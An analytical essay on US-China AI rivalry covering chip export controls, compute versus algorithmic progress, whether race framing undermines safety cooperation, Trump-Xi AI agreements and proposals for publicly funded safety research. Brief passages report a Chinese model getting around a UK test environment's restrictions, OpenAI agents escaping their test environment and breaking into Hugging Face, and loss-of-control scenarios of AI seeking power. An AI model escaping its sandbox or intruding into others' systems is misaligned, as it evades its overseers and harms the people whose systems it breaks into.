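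Very few of the licensed chips seem to have arrived. The records list them as "Approved, not shipped", and Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries approved by Beijing in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China was by then issuing its own import licenses case by case. Each company's allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. So mainland China has received few H200s, as IFP would have wanted, but Beijing's restrictions are at least part of the reason.

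### How much of a lead compute buys

IFP called export controls the main, "and perhaps only", obstacle to China reaching parity in AI. The gap in compute is large. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one. Anthropic cites one estimate that the advantage would be eleven to one if Washington tightened its controls, and another that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. According to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Lin Junyang said while technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models that American labs had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones.

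The gap between the models is much smaller. In April 2025 Fist put DeepSeek about eight months behind the best American models. A year later Chan put China's top models "several months or more" behind, and in May 2026 Anthropic estimated "at least several months". These estimates are rough, and comparisons of public models miss any models American labs haven't released. But there is no sign that the lead grew much over that year, even though Anthropic believes the compute gap was widening.

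Better algorithms probably explain much of the difference. Each year it takes less compute to build a model of a given ability, so a country with a ninth of the compute can match the leader's current model once the requirement has fallen to a ninth. How long that takes depends on how fast algorithms improve. The usual estimate, from data up to 2023, is that the compute needed for the main stage of training falls threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls 16- to 60-fold a year.

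| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time for a ninefold fall |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 24 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 9.5 months |
| 60-fold | 6.5 months |

This estimate is crude because it assumes that the follower learns every new method immediately and devotes the same share of its compute to training as the leader. Still, the faster rates give about the lag that Fist, Chan and Anthropic report. At those rates, raising the compute advantage from ninefold to elevenfold would add less than a month. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which probably requires slowing the spread of methods as well as chips. That may be why it puts so much weight on stopping distillation.

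Anthropic's figures have since made compute look less decisive. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Seven months earlier, the company had written that most gains had historically come from using more compute. Both statements can be true of different periods, but the newer one is more relevant to current policy.

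Fist estimated that training an earlier Claude model, which took 3.65 × 10^25 operations, would have required about 20,000 of DeepSeek's Nvidia chips for three months. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would require about 55,000 chips for the same period. ByteDance's H200 allowance alone would cover that if the company could use all of it. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov suggested that Anthropic's largest models probably used more than 10^26 operations.

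The best reply on behalf of IFP is that finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. The formula resembles the production function Watney applied to AI in 2018, and it gives labor slightly more weight than compute. With the same labor, nine times the compute makes progress about 2.7 times as fast.

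That changes if AI systems take over the research, because the labor would then run on chips too. In the extreme case, the advantage would approach the full nine to one. Parrack also expects compute to translate more and more into speed as AI improves. IFP's premise may therefore fit the next few years better than the last few.

### China's other aims, and its own chips

Chan agrees that the United States would have the decisive advantage if compute and a race to artificial general intelligence were all that mattered, but he doubts that Beijing is mainly running that race. Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and Chinese companies have concentrated on making models cheap to run. Many of their models use only part of their network for each piece of text, and some store their weights as less precise numbers to save memory.

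Many Chinese companies also give their models away. In March 2025 IFP counted about 30 million monthly downloads of Meta's open models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and 15 million of DeepSeek's. By April 2026, according to Chan, Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on the site, and Airbnb's customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Beijing is also pushing AI into physical products, where China's manufacturers give it an advantage. One company, Unitree, made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

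Anthropic considers adoption part of the contest but ranks model ability first, because it expects customers to choose the most capable models. Chinese models have spread widely despite being several months behind, which is evidence against that expectation, although American companies earn far more from their models. Open models also weaken the case for limiting inference chips, since a foreign company can download one and run it on its own hardware.

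Export controls explain only part of the compute gap. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. DeepSeek's founder has said that his company's problem was the chip embargo and never money, but Chan thinks that many Chinese labs, particularly startups, are short of both chips and money.

The controls may also have helped China's chipmakers. Chan argues that American restrictions turned an old ambition for self-sufficiency into an urgent national project. Anthropic replies that Beijing was subsidizing the industry years before the controls, and that Chinese firms still can't make enough advanced chips. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had almost 41 percent. That shift is weaker evidence than it looks, because the controls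 had stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips in China. But Beijing's reluctance to let in H200s that Washington has approved suggests that it now cares a great deal about independence, even when its own AI companies want the chips.

Chan concludes that export controls slow China in the near term but may strengthen its chip industry later. He would keep the controls but use them selectively, and put most of the effort into American AI. How good this tradeoff is depends on when the lead matters most. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, so from its perspective, delaying China by a few years could be worth facing a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s. Someone who expects a longer contest has much more reason to worry about strengthening that industry.

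## Does race framing hinder cooperation on AI safety?

Keeping chips out of China makes sense only if China is a rival worth slowing. Some critics worry about what happens when governments think that way. They argue that race framing, which treats AI development as a contest in which one country's gain is the other's loss, makes both countries less safe. They criticize American officials, AI companies and the framing in general, but don't single out Watney or IFP. How far the criticism applies to Watney and IFP depends on the kind of contest they describe.

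### Competition, races and arms races

In ordinary competition, each country tries to outdo the other, neither wins permanently, and both can end up richer. In a race, whoever crosses the finish line first gains an advantage that the other can't undo, so second place is worth little. An arms race doesn't need a finish line, because each side builds weapons in response to the other, and both may spend heavily and end up less safe.

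Watney mostly describes competition rather than a race. The title of "The Egghead Gap" recalls the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, but the essay doesn't describe a permanent winner. Watney thought recruiting scientists would be worthwhile even if China declined. In his 2023 testimony, he treats "international competition" as something for lawmakers to weigh against regulation.

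The Institute for Progress (IFP) comes closer to describing a race with a finish line. In its June 2025 submission to the White House science office, it wrote that protecting models from theft will be critical to American leadership if AI systems take over AI research. A country whose AI improves itself, or one that steals such a system, might gain a permanent lead. But IFP made this point conditionally, and it used the phrase "American AI leadership".

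The arms race language comes from the government. "The U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race," Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in a clip played on the Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026). One guest, R. David Edelman, a former White House cyber diplomat now at MIT, doubted that the race has a finish line. He said nobody will get "some big memo" when a lab reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can. He thinks power will come from spreading AI through the economy, a process with no obvious end.

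### The objection in three steps

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made the original academic case in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argued that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because it encourages countries to cut corners on safety and makes conflict more likely. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh added that there was little evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence, and that American belief in one could help to start it. The argument goes roughly like this:

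1. Race framing leads each country to expect the other to cheat on any agreement.
2. If the other side will carry on regardless, any delay for safety looks like giving away the lead.
3. Safety work and agreements therefore lose out.

There is suspicion on both sides. When Anthropic called for slower AI development in September 2026, China's state-run Global Times dismissed the idea as a "Cold War" tactic, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). On the American side, the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (2026) argues that Beijing sees AI cooperation mainly as a way to catch up. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Beall (2026) recalls mentioning to a Chinese counterpart in Beijing how long Washington and Moscow had needed to build toward nuclear coordination after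 the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

It is much harder to show that the framing causes the suspicion. The two countries also quarrel over Taiwan, trade and stolen technology, and they would distrust each other even if nobody used the word "race". Edelman's own view weakens the first step, because he thinks American officials mostly use the race to justify policies they already wanted. If he is right, dropping the word would change less than the critics hope. He does think the idea is more deeply held in China.

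The evidence for the second step is better. Ryan Hass, who hosted the Brookings discussion, said the Trump administration often cites the race to explain why it wants to limit regulation of AI companies. The journalist Derek Thompson often hears a version of the argument from people in the industry. The version he describes in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) is that America must slow down before it loses control of AI, but it can't unless China does, and China won't.

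Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told Thompson that this prisoner's dilemma is real. In a prisoner's dilemma, both countries would be better off if both slowed down, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the other does. These incentives are plausible if coming second would be a catastrophe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that it would be, because a Chinese superintelligence could disable America's cyber and nuclear forces. Sheehan replied that nuclear security specialists find this very hard to believe.

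If Sheehan is right about that, the dilemma may be milder than he allows. If second place is survivable and a serious accident would hurt everyone, each country might prefer to slow down as long as the other did too, and the main problem would be checking that it had. The strongest argument against race framing is probably that it exaggerates how bad it would be to come second, and so makes a verification problem look hopeless.

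AI companies also hurry because they compete with one another, and better relations with Beijing wouldn't remove that pressure. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke points out in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) that AI executives blame China for a pace that seems to owe more to this competition. IFP had blamed the same competition for weak security at American labs.

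### What Chinese officials and researchers fear

At least on paper, China's government has addressed AI safety while trying to catch up. If the third step were generally true, it should be neglecting safety instead. China's internet regulator first included "loss of control", meaning AI that escapes effective human oversight, in a safety framework in September 2024. It said it could not rule out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. A year later it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked the principle to threats to human survival.

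President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". Since May, Chinese guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, have required developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behavior. The guidelines also leave the final decision with the user. Unlike Anthropic, China hasn't proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, but its standards let developers commission outside safety assessments.

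Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that a more recent Chinese framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, and that Chinese researchers have also acknowledged the risks. She wants companies and researchers in both countries to have direct channels for sharing safety information.

Beijing doesn't necessarily share Silicon Valley's fears. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Sheehan told Thompson that Americans fit every accident and every solved math problem into a story about approaching AGI, whereas China's leaders don't have that conclusion in mind. Some of their fear is of America. In September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical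 infrastructure. That kind of fear could lead to talks or prompt China to build similar models.

Good rules don't guarantee safe models, either. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

The evidence that Chinese labs want AGI has grown since Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2025. Thompson cites leaked remarks to investors from May 2026 in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, showed he was committed to building it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who calls himself an outlier, thinks Chinese companies take self-improving AI more seriously than most observers believe. The Chinese government may still care more about factories and hospitals, but it is getting harder to argue that only Americans are trying to reach AGI.

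### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments have reached agreements while competing. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that a human, not AI, must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). Progress then stalled. In February 2026, both countries declined to sign a declaration on military AI that 35 others signed at a summit in Spain, according to RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026).

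Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May. Afterward, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. This goal is easier to share than most because neither government wants terrorists to have such a model.

The next meeting, in Washington in September, produced more definite plans. The leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue", according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two sides also planned a memorandum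 on preventing military crises, though the Chinese account gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and AI should not launch major military action on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 nuclear commitment. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer studies each target or presses a button once.

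Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again, extending them to chips in foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent. In Shenzhen, Trump spoke against global AI regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent saw no conflict between competing with China and agreeing on military AI, and in the same interview he said American labs had to keep their lead.

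So the third step of the objection is too strong. Governments that talk about winning can still agree on things. But the agreements so far don't limit how either country trains its models or let anyone inspect a data center, and neither country has had to give up a capability it wanted. The September dialogue is close to Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University's proposal in *How the US and China can step back from the battle* to start by sharing information about risks without expecting an agreement. Race framing may do more harm when the talks reach measures that would require one side to give up part of its lead.

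### Watney's answer: pay for the research

In his testimony, Watney argues that companies would neglect some safety research even if China didn't exist, because the public benefits while whoever does the work bears the costs. He therefore wanted the federal government to pay for this research, and chose four priorities.

The first was interpretability, research into how an AI model produces its outputs. A company earns more from a new product than from a general understanding of models, so Watney wanted a public effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project. The second was defensive cybersecurity. One approach, confidential computing, could keep a model's weights encrypted even while chips are using them, so a thief would have to tamper with the hardware. The technique was still immature and slowed the chips down a lot. He also wanted AI to find and fix security holes before a small group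 could use similar systems to shut down hospitals or a regional power grid.

Watney also wanted better evaluations, because companies can choose tests on which their models do well, and many of the tests were simple multiple-choice exams. He suggested a public leaderboard like the one the National Institute of Standards and Technology runs for face recognition. Finally, he wanted privacy techniques that let developers train models without collecting everyone's data in one place. In a footnote, he suggested these might help democracies compete internationally without giving up their citizens' privacy.

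As an example of private funding, Watney cited the $1 million grant program OpenAI had started for defensive cybersecurity, which he called "orders of magnitude too small" to shape research.

Watney summed up the case for this spending by saying that "governance is downstream of technological feasibility". Congress could require banks to explain why an AI model refused someone a loan, but the law would achieve little if nobody could find out why. Better research makes more rules possible and existing tradeoffs less painful. One risk of this argument is that a company can always say a safety standard isn't feasible yet. Rules can also lead to new technology, and IFP's conditional export controls depend on this.

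In 2025 IFP framed the idea as a question of timing. It argued that the industry, left alone, will build whatever is easiest and most profitable first, so the government should fund faster vaccine discovery before AI can help design biological weapons, and automated repair of old software before AI reaches superhuman skill at hacking. This approach is attractive partly because it doesn't require anyone's cooperation, since a vaccine works against a pathogen whether an American or a Chinese model helped design it.

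For cybersecurity, the window may already have closed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped their test environment broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Defensive technology also helps less against a system that its own developers can't control.

Watney never mentions an agreement with China in his testimony, so he doesn't directly answer the critics' main concern. But some of IFP's proposals would help with such an agreement. IFP wants data centers abroad to be able to prove that they aren't training advanced models for Chinese developers, without revealing what else they are doing. The same technology could let two governments check that neither was breaking a limit on training. Watney's principle applies to treaties too, since countries are unlikely to accept a limit that nobody can verify. However, IFP designed the checks to enforce controls against China, so Beijing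 would have good reason to distrust them unless its own engineers had helped to build them.

### Who gains from open interpretability research?

If an American university used a federal grant to discover a reliable way to detect hidden aims in AI models, and published it, DeepSeek could use the method the next day. That would help safety, because both countries' models would become easier to check. Someone who sees the two countries as racing might be less pleased, because the Chinese lab would have saved money and computing power that it could spend on making its models more capable.

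This worry has some basis. Chorzempa says Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and expect to piggyback on American alignment and security work. Interpretability can also make a model more useful, because developers who understand a model can control it more precisely.

Even so, the case for publishing looks stronger. Airbnb and many American startups build on Chinese models, so safer Chinese models protect Americans directly. Openness has also helped in the other direction. The Straits Times reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to investigate the July break-in because the more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Researchers also seem to have kept cooperating. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in a student-journal essay contest, finds that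 joint research on AI governance increased while cooperation on policy broke down.

Watney's 2023 proposal is compatible with publishing the research. He justified interpretability by the public's need for trustworthy AI, and a Chinese lab's use of the results wouldn't undermine that goal. It is harder to tell whether IFP's 2025 version is compatible with publishing. It kept the comparison with the Human Genome Project but suggested running the program through defense agencies, partly to understand "the capabilities of adversary systems". It would fund the work through prizes and promises to buy methods that work, and it left open whether the winners would publish them. A defense agency that could see inside a rival's models might well want to keep the method secret.

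### The price of safety and the value of a lead

The blogger Scott Alexander accepts the race for the sake of argument but denies that safety rules would make America lose it. In his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he estimated that testing a model for dangerous abilities would cost perhaps $25 million, while training a future model would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI labs told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the real cost of testing to about 1 percent of the cost of training. He added another 1 percent for outside audits and for chips that report their location. If America has ten times China's compute, a 2 percent cost would reduce its effective advantage to about 9.8 times.

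The loss is even smaller in terms of time. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given model sixfold a year, a 2 percent increase in cost amounts to a delay of about four days. But Alexander also considers a case in which ten rules each add 10 percent. That would double the cost of training and cause a delay of four to five months, a large part of the current American lead. His argument works well for the modest rules he had in mind. It wouldn't reassure anyone about a long pause, which is why most people who want a pause want China to join it.

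Alexander also thinks some safety rules would help America compete, because data centers that can contain a dangerous AI are harder for spies to enter. In his view, selling advanced chips to China would shrink America's lead far more than any safety law under discussion. He also suggests that if America took safety seriously, Chinese officials who want to do the same might have more room to act. He therefore supports much of what the critics want without giving up the race.

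Some people go further and argue that a bigger American lead would make agreement easier. CFR recommended combining narrow talks with tighter export controls, reasoning that China would have less leverage if it were further behind. Beall also thought Trump had the stronger negotiating position. A large lead would at least let America slow down for a while without falling behind.

The events of November don't settle the matter. New chip restrictions didn't stop Xi from agreeing to a principle on military AI, but nothing suggests they led him to agree, and he had already accepted the nuclear version in 2024. A country that is far behind may also see a proposed limit as a plan to keep it there. To persuade it otherwise, the leading country would probably have to offer something valuable, such as access to chips or a slowdown of its own. Bessent has offered neither, and Washington gains little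 bargaining power from a lead it will never trade away.
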